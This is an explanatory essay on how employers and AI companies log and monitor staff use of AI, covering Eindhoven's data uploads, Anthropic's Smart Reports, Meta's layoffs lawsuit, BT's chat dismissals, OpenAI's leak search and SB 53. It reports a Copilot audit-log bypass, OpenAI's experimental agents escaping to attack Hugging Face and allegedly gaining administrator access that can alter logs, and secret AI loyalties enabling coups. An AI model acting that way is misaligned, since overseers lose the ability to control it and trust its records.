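Illingworth relays Dutch press reports of a case in which the employer had no such record. In the autumn of 2025, people working for the city council in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, put personal details of residents and colleagues into ChatGPT and other public AI websites. Care and support departments were the source of most of this data, which included documents under the Dutch Youth Act, internal reports and CVs. The council discovered the uploads when it sampled its outgoing data traffic. On 23 October 2025 it notified the national privacy regulator and barred its employees from using such sites.

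The council could not establish how much its staff had uploaded in total. In June 2026 the national broadcaster NOS reported that they had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The council had asked OpenAI to delete them but was still waiting for confirmation.

The council found the problem without reading anyone's chats, but could not measure its extent. If staff had used council-managed accounts, the council could have listed the files, identified whose data they contained and deleted them itself. A family whose youth-care file ended up on a public website has a strong interest in a log of those files, and probably no other way of learning that this happened.

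An employer can also try to stop such a leak before it happens. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for organisations introducing Claude, describes an optional check that sends every prompt to a server run by the employer's security team or its vendor. The server allows or refuses the prompt before Claude answers. This protects residents better than a log, which only helps afterwards, but software then inspects everything staff type.

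A log of AI use is also less useful if it is incomplete. In July 2025 Zack Korman, a security researcher at the company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file, if the user asked it not to link to the file in its answer. An employee about to join a competitor could have collected the contents of confidential documents this way, and an investigator who later checked the log would have found no record of those documents being opened.

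Korman reported the flaw and wrote that August that Microsoft had fixed it but did not plan to notify customers. Microsoft told Korman that it would not give the flaw a public vulnerability number because the fix reached customers automatically. The fix left the old logs wrong, so that reasoning fits this flaw less well than one whose effects end when the software is repaired. A company that had relied on the old logs to clear or accuse somebody had no reason to look at them again.

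### Smart Reports

Anthropic's Smart Reports give managers more detail than message counts without requiring them to read transcripts. The feature is in beta for Enterprise customers and is off until an Owner turns it on. According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, a person with access picks a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to cover, and can add their own questions. Claude then reads a sample of the team's transcripts, sorts them into kinds of work, attaches the cost of each kind and writes up the result.

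The reader can click on a kind of work to see its sessions, ranked by cost, each with a date, the type of output and a one-paragraph summary. The report also lists obstacles the team faced and counts the sessions that produced nothing usable. Owners and administrators can run reports, and an Owner can let team leads run them for their own groups.

In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, Wilkins (2026) objected that the reports let managers directly oversee how efficient their staff seem. Wilkins also doubted that hiding names would work, because people had used ordinary language models to identify individuals in an earlier dataset that Anthropic had anonymised. The reports have more safeguards than the headline suggests, but these safeguards mostly protect staff from their immediate managers.

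#### Hidden names and the log of unmasking

By default, reports show "User" in place of every name. Readers can reveal names only if an Owner turns on a setting that allows it. Even then, names stay hidden until a reader asks to see them, and the system logs each request.

Anthropic's *Consultar actividades de cumplimiento*, a reference page for programmers, lists one log entry for viewing a Smart Report with names and another for changing the setting that allows it. Both belong to the log of actions, which is kept for six years but records activity only while the compliance API is on. The Primary Owner decides whether to turn it on. If it is off, viewing a report with names apparently leaves no entry in that log. Owners can also export a simpler audit log covering the past 180 days, but the events listed in Anthropic's *Access audit logs* include none for Smart Reports.

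When the log is on, only people with a key can read it, and the organisation's owners and administrators create the keys. One Owner could allow unmasking, reveal a name and be among the few people able to see the log entry about it. The help page doesn't mention notifying the employee. In *Visibility*, Anthropic tells employers that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control" and recommends sending the log to a security review with a named reviewer. That would be a real check if the reviewer were willing to question an Owner, but in a firm of 30 people the reviewer and the Owner may be the same person.

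#### A team of three

If only one member of a three-person legal department handles redundancies, a summary such as "compared severance terms in three draft contracts" identifies that person as clearly as an email address would. The employer can tell who it is without unmasking the user, so the unmasking log has no record of it.

Anthropic gives no minimum team size for a report, whereas OpenAI requires at least ten people for its chart of tasks by group. An Owner can also create groups by hand, and nothing on the help page rules out a group of one. Usage figures make it easier to guess whose session a report describes. If the report shows a session on 14 October and the activity data shows that only one person in a group of three used Claude that day, the employer can tell whose session it was. A minimum of ten people per report would remove most of this problem, but it would make the feature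 useless to small teams.

#### Topics the reports leave out

Claude writes no summary for some topics, and nobody at the employer can change this. They include union activity, co-workers discussing pay, harassment complaints, whistleblower reports, health, political and religious views, and feelings about a named colleague. Readers can't ask custom questions about these topics either. The list is a good one, clearly written with bad managers in mind.

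Withholding a summary depends on Claude recognising the topic. The insurance clerk in the invented log entry asked about going to the regulator, so there should be no summary of that session. But if the clerk had asked Claude only to summarise the rules on mis-sold policies, while still planning to go to the regulator, the session would look like ordinary work and the manager could read a summary of it.

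A missing summary may also suggest that a session touched on a sensitive topic. Anthropic promises that personal conversations appear only as a total, not as individual sessions. For other sensitive topics, it promises only that there will be no summary. If those sessions are still listed with a date and a cost, a manager of a small team may wonder why one has no summary.

#### The way around

These safeguards don't apply to the compliance API. Anthropic's instructions for it don't mention any withheld topics, and every chat includes an email address. The clerk's question, which a Smart Report should leave out, would appear in the export word for word. So the safeguards protect staff from a curious team lead who can open only the reports, but not from an Owner who has a key.

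Zero data retention is the only arrangement that limits both Smart Reports and the compliance API. If it covers a company's use of Claude Code, neither includes those sessions. To get that protection, employers give up their own record of the sessions, so they can't use it to investigate a leak.

#### The rule about employment decisions

Anthropic's help page states that the reports "should not be used for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions". It describes nothing in the product that enforces this, and Anthropic has no obvious way of knowing what a manager does after reading a report. A manager would also want some of the contents for an appraisal, such as the cost of each session and the number of sessions that produced no result. The page on the ordinary dashboards has no such warning, even though those dashboards rank people by name without any unmasking.

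The warning might still help an employee challenge a dismissal, because it shows that the employer used the report against the supplier's advice. But the employee would first have to show that somebody had read the report with names visible, and the evidence for that is in the employer's log.

### What staff are told

OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on a notice when an account begins to tell employees about employer access. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* repeats the notice, which warns that an administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete data in the account. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* similarly tells staff that the Primary Owner can request exports that may contain their conversations, and refers them to that person for the employer's own policy. Employees would not learn from such a notice that someone had read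 their chats. Some European employers also have to consult staff representatives before they introduce monitoring.

OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms were also misleading for a time. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, they stated that only end users could view their own conversations until 28 May 2026, when OpenAI changed them to state that administrators can view, export and delete those conversations. But the compliance API already existed in 2025, when OpenAI asked administrators in its guidance whether they planned to connect it.

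The suppliers' documents show what an employer could do with a prompt, but not whether any employer has disciplined someone for one. Anthropic's warning suggests that the company foresaw this. According to Illingworth, the response in Eindhoven was to ban the websites. Cases of discipline would be hard for outsiders to count. Marci Bakely could look up a police chief's searches on a public website, but an office worker who loses a job over a prompt may never see the log entry unless the dispute reaches a court.

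## Meta's monitoring of its staff and the 2026 layoffs lawsuit

In July 2026, 26 current and former Meta employees sued the company over a round of layoffs. They allege that AI systems used records of their work to select them for layoff because they had taken medical or family leave. Meta says that people made the decisions. The company holds records that could show who is right, but the employees have not seen them.

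### A tool for training AI

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), software for their work computers that captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta uses the recordings to train its AI models, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers*. In LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a spokesperson explains that Meta is building agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on computers, and that its models need "real examples of how people actually use them".

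That explanation is credible. The internet has plenty of text for a model to learn from, but few recordings of people finding the right option in a drop-down menu. Computing's *'Very dystopian'* reported that staff were uneasy all the same. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes people on edge because news of MCI and of new layoffs arrived in the same week.

Meta planned to cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, an internal memo said the cuts would make the company more efficient and offset its other investments. The cuts began on 20 May. Meta scaled back the monitoring in June, after staff protests, but by then it had drawn up the list of people to dismiss.

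### What the employees allege

The 26 employees sued anonymously on 13 July in federal court in California. According to Carrier Management (2026), the case appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

The plaintiffs claim that Meta used a "constellation" of internal systems to score, rank and select people. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists these from the complaint: Metamate, Meta's in-house chatbot; "second brain" agents trained on an employee's own messages and documents; dashboards of how many tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure use) each person used; and AI-assisted tools for performance reviews. The complaint also describes a productivity score built from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email. *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff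 decisions were made by AI, not humans* reports that the complaint also says dashboards classed employees by how far they had adopted Meta's AI tools.

All 26 say that they took protected leave, which the law forbids employers to hold against them. The core of their complaint is that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by somebody who is away. Suppose that two engineers each use 500,000 tokens in a normal week, and that one of them spends 16 weeks of a half-year on parental leave:

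At work throughout: 26 weeks × 500,000 = 13 million tokens

On leave for 16 weeks: 10 weeks × 500,000 = 5 million tokens

A ranking by total use puts the second engineer far below the first, although they work in the same way. Dividing by weeks worked would correct most of the gap, but an engineer who was away while colleagues learned a new tool may still use it less for a while after returning. The employees allege that Meta made no allowance for leave.

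Fortune (2026) reports that a plaintiff with a serious health condition says a manager warned him that taking leave would put him on the layoff list. If that is true, the manager may have broken the law, but the warning would fit Meta's account that people, rather than software, made the decisions.

### How function creep would work here

The employees' case amounts to an accusation of function creep, in four steps.

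1. Meta records how staff use their computers so that AI agents can learn to do the same. Meta announced this itself.
2. The recordings can be tied to people. For training an agent it hardly matters who clicked, but a work laptop normally belongs to one employee, so attribution comes free unless somebody strips it out.
3. Somebody turns the activity into a number for each person. The employees allege that Meta had such a score.
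4. Managers who need to choose 8,000 people consult the number because it is there. The employees allege this too, and Meta denies it.

These steps can follow one another without anyone planning them from the start. The third might begin as a way to find teams that need training, and the fourth might begin as a shortcut for a manager with two days to cut a department. Staff would normally hear only about the first step.

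The link between MCI and the layoffs is weaker than the order of events may suggest. Staff learned of MCI about four weeks before the cuts began, so its recordings could have covered only a short period, and Meta may have made its choices earlier. The complaint also mentions browser history and email, which go beyond the clicks, keystrokes and screenshots described in the April announcement. If Meta scored its staff by their activity, it probably used mostly older records, such as security logs.

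### Whether "people made the decisions" settles it

Meta's reply relies on a sworn statement by Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department. Sellers reports that, according to Doan, business leaders chose whom to lay off by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. Doan also stated that AI selected no one and that leave and disability played no part. Meta's spokesperson called the lawsuit's claims baseless.

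Both sides could be partly right. A manager who sorts a department by past ratings has made a human decision, but if those ratings depended partly on AI use, the logs still influenced it. The employees allege that the ratings did depend on AI use. Meta denies basing either layoffs or performance reviews on it. The dispute is therefore more about what went into the ratings than about whether software chose whom to lay off, and a statement that people made the decisions doesn't resolve it.

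### Why the employees need the logs

On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the layoffs with a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can hear more. He found that the employees had no evidence of how Meta had used AI because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that Orrick felt bound to take Meta at its word, since the employees could not rebut it. The employees' lawyers said that "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information" and have publicly asked current and former Meta staff to come forward.

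The employees asked the court to order Meta to preserve all its data, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. They object to the collection of their keystrokes but now need Meta to keep the records. A short retention period, which would normally protect them, could destroy their evidence.

The keystroke logs alone would not be enough, because they record what employees did and the lawsuit is about what managers did. The useful records would be the list of who opened which dashboard in April and May, the drafts of the layoff list, and the instructions that went with those drafts. If Meta logged its employees in more detail than its managers' use of the scores, its more detailed records would be less relevant to the lawsuit.

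Some evidence of discrimination doesn't depend on AI logs. For example, if people who had taken leave made up 6% of the workforce but 15% of those dismissed, the gap would be suspicious whatever its cause. Carlton Fields, a law firm, notes that federal law restricts selection criteria that seem neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without justification. New California rules apply the same idea to automated decision systems. Meta also holds the data needed to compare these rates, and the 26 plaintiffs, about one in 300 of the people laid off, are too few to work them out from their own cases.

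### Where the case stands

Orrick found "serious questions going to the merits" but refused the order, mainly because money could later compensate for most of the losses, such as pay and health insurance. Four of the 26 hold work visas that Meta sponsors and had up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. He treated their situation differently and ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected them.

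A private arbitrator will decide the merits, because the employees agreed to arbitration when Meta hired them. Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*, reports that they have already started arbitration, and that Orrick expects the exchange of evidence there to test whether Meta's witnesses are credible. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to win a longer-lasting injunction either. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, adds that he thought their request for an independent audit of the layoffs was better suited to arbitration.

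An arbitrator can order Meta to hand over records, so the employees may still see them, though the public probably won't. Arbitration is confidential, and each employee goes through it alone. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees in other cases, told Wiessner that even someone who proved that a system discriminated would have no way of telling colleagues. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer whom Black interviewed, expects confidential outcomes that set little precedent.

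### AI use as a measure of performance

Other employers have been open about counting AI use. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shop platform Shopify, told staff that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers to consider AI use when judging performance. Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not having tried the company's AI tools. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking some senior staff's weekly log-ins to its AI tools, and that regular use would count towards promotion.

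Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, had told staff in a memo that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in reviews from 2026. The memo does not contradict Meta's denial, because impact means what people achieve with AI, not how much they use it. But impact is hard to measure and tokens are easy to count, so an arbitrator may want to know whether managers judged impact separately from token counts.

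An employer can reasonably ask why someone refuses to use an AI tool that saves two hours a week. But counting log-ins is a poor way to find out who uses it, because it rewards people who open the tool on Monday morning and close it again. It also fills the log with pointless prompts, making it harder for an investigator to search.

Tying promotion to AI use also takes away an employee's simplest protection, which is to stay off the company chatbot. The insurance clerk in the invented log entry could have avoided leaving a record that way, but doing so would hurt the clerk's chances of promotion if promotion depended on using it.

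### Research on whether monitoring works

Employers usually defend monitoring by saying it improves work or reduces misconduct, and researchers have tested both claims. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples covering about 23,000 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring raised stress whatever form it took, though staff viewed it more favorably when it was open and less intrusive.

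Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar results in a separate meta-analysis of 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with harmful behaviour at work. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, so these are small. Monitoring accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in stress between people (0.11 squared is about 0.012).

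For *Stripped of Agency*, which first appeared in 2021, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring admitted to more unapproved breaks, deliberate slowness and theft. The survey alone can't show that monitoring causes misconduct, because employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave. The researchers therefore gave about 200 other employees a set of tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers suggest that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect shrank when employees felt fairly treated.

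*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), a field study of 392 American restaurants, found the opposite. The owners installed software that looked for signs of theft in waiters' sales records. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because the same waiters changed how they worked. The results may differ because the software searched for one kind of misconduct and sent managers specific alerts, while participants in the cheating experiment knew only that somebody was watching. If so, that favours narrow checks, such as Flock's alerts for repeated searches of one car, over a general record of everything staff do.

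Whether a person or an algorithm does the monitoring also seems to matter. In *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments with just under 1,200 people in total. Participants criticised monitoring by an algorithm more than monitoring by a person in three of the four, and came up with fewer ideas under it in the two that measured this. In the largest, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They were less inclined to resist the algorithm if told it would help them develop than if told it would evaluate them. An employer therefore has a reason to promise that the data are for training only, and staff who relaxed because of that promise would have more to lose if the purpose changed.

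None of these studies concerned logs of AI prompts. Much of the research measures work that is easy to count, such as calls answered or puzzles solved, and productivity figures would not include the questions that staff decide not to ask a logged chatbot. Experiments also last minutes or hours, and the participants have just heard that someone is watching, whereas an employee with a logged chatbot account may forget about the log for months. A log might also help after a leak like the one in Eindhoven, which is a separate reason for keeping one, but studies of average performance don't test this.

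### The British proposals

The British government consulted on this kind of monitoring from 8 July to 30 September 2026. Its consultation paper, *Make Work Pay* (2026), covers digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions from it. That would include a productivity score and, it seems, a dashboard that ranks staff by chatbot messages. The paper cites a 2025 survey in which one in three UK managers said their organisation actively monitored digital activity, but notes that estimates of monitoring range from 20% to 85%.

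British data protection law already requires employers to have a clear purpose for the data they collect and forbids them to keep or use it beyond that purpose. Function creep of the kind alleged at Meta would probably be unlawful there. The government worries that employers do not always understand or follow the rules. It proposes eight principles, under which employers should, among other things, avoid "scope-creep" as new features appear and consider checking whether performance scores put part-time or disabled staff at a disadvantage.

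The paper also distinguishes between two practices that are conflated in the Meta case. In a solely automated decision, no person is meaningfully involved, and the law gives workers the right to an explanation, to human review and to challenge the decision. In algorithmic management, software produces a score and a manager decides. The paper acknowledges that algorithmic management can become solely automated decision-making if the manager's review is a token one. Checking this would require knowing how long the manager spent on the case and how often managers overruled the score.

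It is not yet clear how binding any of this will be. BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* describes options ranging from guidance or a statutory code to a legal duty to consult workers before introducing certain tools, with compensation if an employer fails to consult. Such a duty would have given staff a say over a tool like MCI before it was installed on their laptops. It would help less with later uses of the data, unless employers had to consult again about each new one.

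### Twelve dismissals at BT

A case from Dundee shows how an employer can misread a log that is complete and accurate. In January 2025 somebody reported misuse of Microsoft Teams, a workplace messaging system, at a BT call centre. Investigators searched more than three months of staff messages for worrying language, and the telecoms company dismissed 12 people. One of them, Jack Caird, took BT to an employment tribunal. The Employment Tribunals (Scotland) judgment *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc* describes the events.

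The search had produced three chats. In one, Caird called a colleague an "Arab bastard". The colleague supports the football club Dundee United, whose fans are known as the Arabs, and Caird supports its rival. In the second he was sarcastic about Islamophobia Awareness Month, and a colleague replied with a remark about bombing it. In the third he mentioned a plan to visit Auschwitz, and a colleague answered with a joke about shoes.

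Caird's line manager showed him the messages in a 15-minute call, asked him no questions, and recommended treating the case as gross misconduct. The manager who dismissed him accepted the football explanation but relied on the sarcastic comment and on Caird's failure to report his colleagues' remarks, which was not among the charges. Caird had always said he was only questioning why the event lasted a month. His first message in the log supported this, because it complained about "a full month", but neither the dismissing manager nor the appeal manager had taken account of it. The appeal manager seemed surprised when he saw it at the hearing.

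The tribunal ruled the dismissal unfair in November 2025 and awarded Caird £10,926.46, with no deduction for his own conduct. BT had encouraged staff to talk on Teams since the pandemic and had never told them to keep private chat off it. In a separate Scottish case, a tribunal ordered BT to pay a total of £57,948 to two call-centre workers it had fired over chat remarks. BT had not trained staff in how to use the platform (Vioque, 2026, *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks*).

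A search for alarming words would work the same way on chatbot prompts, and would probably produce more false alarms, since prompts contain a lot of pasted text. AI also had a small part in Caird's case. The manager who heard his appeal recorded the meeting, and the tribunal received a summary of the transcript written by Microsoft's Copilot, but not the transcript itself.

Caird, who had no lawyer, won because he could show the judge the full chat and question the managers about the line they had missed. The judgment was public. The Meta employees would need the same access to Meta's records, and any ruling they win may stay private.

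## Logs inside AI companies: finding leakers and checking leaders

BT's investigators searched staff messages for worrying words, but OpenAI's security staff reportedly have a far more flexible tool. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff feed it to a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The system then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays the report.

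The report relies on one unnamed person. It is unclear whether the search has caught anyone, whether the system can read employees' own conversations with ChatGPT, or whether anyone logs the security team's searches. It is also unclear how this version of ChatGPT differs from the standard one. OpenAI's engineers have described an internal agent that answers staff questions from Slack, Google Docs and other company data, and The Decoder suggests the leak search may use the same design.

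### From an article to a list of names

To trace an article to a leaker, the software has to find documents containing the same facts and look up who could open them. Someone then has to decide which of those people talked to a reporter.

The search can go wrong at each point. The same fact may appear in a slide deck, a calendar invitation and a dozen Slack threads, and the reporter may have heard it from an investor who has never used OpenAI's systems. The Decoder describes a list of people who had access, while the summary of the original article, Palazzolo's *Source*, mentions access logs, which normally show who opened a file and when. A list of people with permission to open a file is weaker evidence because it also includes those who never opened it.

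Even a perfect access log leaves a bigger problem, which is that many people read a file and very few leak it. Suppose that 200 employees opened a file and one of them passed its contents to a reporter. The list alone gives each of them a 0.5% chance of being the leaker. Now suppose that the security team looks for a second sign, such as email contact with a news outlet, and that 80% of leakers show this sign but so do 5% of everybody else:

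Leakers flagged: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

Innocent readers flagged: 199 × 0.05 = about 10

Chance that a flagged person is the leaker: 0.8 ÷ 10.8 = about 7%

So about 13 out of every 14 people flagged would be innocent, even though only 5% of innocent people show the sign. If the leaker heard the news in a meeting and never opened the file, everyone flagged would be innocent, and no one could tell this from the result.

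A second leak shortens the list of suspects. If one person leaked two files, and 200 people opened the first, 60 opened the second and 12 opened both, only those 12 remain suspects. But people whose jobs require them to read widely will be on every list, and at an AI company they include safety researchers who follow several teams' work. In the Winner case, the NSA's print log left only six suspects, and investigators still relied on an unrelated email to choose among them.

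A list of this kind is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it isn't enough to support a conclusion. BT's managers misread three short chats that they had in front of them, and a chatbot's fluent summary could make a weak match look stronger than it is.

### Why a company hunts leakers

OpenAI has good reasons to look for leakers. Competitors can use a leaked training method without paying to discover it, and a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has the model. California law treats unauthorised access to weights that leads to injury or loss of property as a critical safety incident, which developers must report within 15 days. A company without access records would struggle to do so.

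Some leaks also set back safety work. In September 2026, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI later fired wrote that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

Other leaks reveal information the public has a strong interest in knowing, as when insiders disclosed that OpenAI had flagged a user's account before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The search compares texts, so it works equally well for finding an employee who sells secrets and one who exposes negligence.

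### Three dismissals in October 2026

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and news of their dismissal broke on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked the site for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent audit, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

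OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed violations of company policy (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not published specifics. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

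Korbak's account is different. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and adds, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that internal policies for the investigation were still developing as it went on. OpenAI replied that they had broken "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Email logs could show what Korbak sent to METR and when, but not whether the rules at the time allowed it.

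Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. A mail log would presumably show her account opening a sensitive message from that mailbox. According to Wang, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own, and when she clicked on one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If this is right, OpenAI's records should include both her request to IT and her message to the executive, but like the Meta employees, she would need her former employer's files to prove it.

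Nothing public connects the leak search with these dismissals. The researchers deny being the source of the September article and say they don't know who was. They mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They write that their firing has left former colleagues afraid to speak up. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing its rules for talking to outside auditors, as they ask.

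### What California protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was partly meant for employees in this position. It extended an older rule that protected only reports of law-breaking. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for those with revenue above $500 million. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, counted OpenAI as the only known company in the larger group in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026).

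| | Older rule, for all employees | SB 53's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A suspected violation of law, which now includes SB 53 itself | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law |
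| To whom | A government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in the same protected group with power to investigate or correct the problem |

Neither rule lists journalists, as the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, confirms for SB 53. So a leak search that starts from a news article mostly looks for people these rules do not protect. METR isn't on the list either, so if Korbak is right about why OpenAI fired him, SB 53 would probably not help him unless his messages also went to someone on the list. The researchers' letter does not invoke the law.

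The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI worries that having to estimate the harm will deter people from reporting, since nobody can put a reliable number on a new danger. It also notes that nobody yet knows how many employees count as responsible for these risks. The protections don't cover contractors, though AI companies often use them to test models. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, consider the protections inadequate as written, but think the state could make up for this by interpreting them generously.

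The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent, because the employee can win damages, a court order and, according to the California Legislature's summary of the act, attorney's fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove it would have dismissed them anyway. That rule matters a great deal when the company holds the logs. But the employee still has to show that the company knew or suspected who had reported, and the best evidence of that might be the results of a leak search.

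#### An anonymous channel in a searchable company

Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the company's response, and the board gets a summary every quarter, so a manager cannot easily hide a complaint.

An anonymous report still contains facts, and OpenAI's system reportedly matches facts to files. Someone with access to both the system and the reports could paste in an anonymous complaint as easily as a news article. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done so, and retaliation against a protected reporter would be illegal. But LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals a danger or a violation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry and then loses their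 anonymity may have no claim under SB 53.

The simplest safeguard would be to bar the security team from running such searches on reports from the channel, and to record every leak search in a log that someone outside the team can read. Otherwise, nobody checks the security team's own access to files, though it investigates everyone else's.

### Logging the people at the top

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, worry less about employees than about the heads of AI companies and governments. They propose logging how these leaders use the most capable AI and letting several independent parties see the logs.

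Seizing power has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and some of them refuse or warn others. AI that can do their work would remove the need to persuade them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a seizure of power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader personally. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every test and later act on those loyalties. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

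Logging is most useful against insiders who keep strong models to themselves, because they have to use those models to gain an advantage. It could also catch some attempts to build a secret loyalty into a model, since somebody has to give the training instructions. It would do little to stop a president who openly orders an army of loyal machines, which is a problem for legislatures and courts.

For logs to work as a check on a company's leaders, every session with the strongest models, including the chief executive's, would have to go through the same logged system. Each entry would record who gave the instruction, what they asked for, how much computing the request used and whether someone had switched off the model's safeguards. The board, a government agency and an outside auditor might each have their own copy to review, so that no one person could delete an entry or decide who sees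 it.

Reading these logs would be manageable compared with reviewing searches of police cameras. If 20 people had such access and each ran 50 sessions a day, auditors would have 1,000 sessions to read, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. The total would rise quickly if one instruction started hundreds of agents that worked for days, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors would then need AI to read the logs, and would be wise to use a model from a different company.

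### The case against opening the logs

The most obvious objection is secrecy. A chief executive's prompts would include unreleased research, security flaws, legal advice and perhaps government secrets, and a spy could hardly ask for a better file. Adding readers protects against a corrupt or intimidated auditor but makes a leak more likely. To see the trade-off, assume that each reader has a 20% chance of falling under the leader's influence and a 5% chance of leaking in a year, and that these chances are independent:

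| Number of readers | Chance that all are under the leader's influence | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

The numbers are invented, but based on them, the second and third readers seem to add most of the protection. Readers might also get access in stages, seeing metadata first and asking for the content only when something looks odd, such as one account using a huge amount of computing power for a project the board has never heard of.

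The assumption that readers are independent is the weak point. If the same president appoints all three, or the same company pays them, the chance of capture stays close to 20% however many there are. The oversight board that examined American surveillance had one member left by April 2026. Outside auditors of AI companies have even less security, because they usually work by invitation, and the employees who deal with them can lose their jobs. It would help to have different institutions appoint the readers, and to give them fixed terms and a legal right of access. None of these would be hard to write into law.

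Leaders who control the logging system are harder to check, because the engineers who run it report to them. The police chief in Braselton was in a similar position, in charge of the department whose logs recorded his searches. A chief executive could ask for an account that bypasses the log, or copy a model onto other machines. AI agents can also threaten the system. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical company systems, and an administrator can often alter logs.

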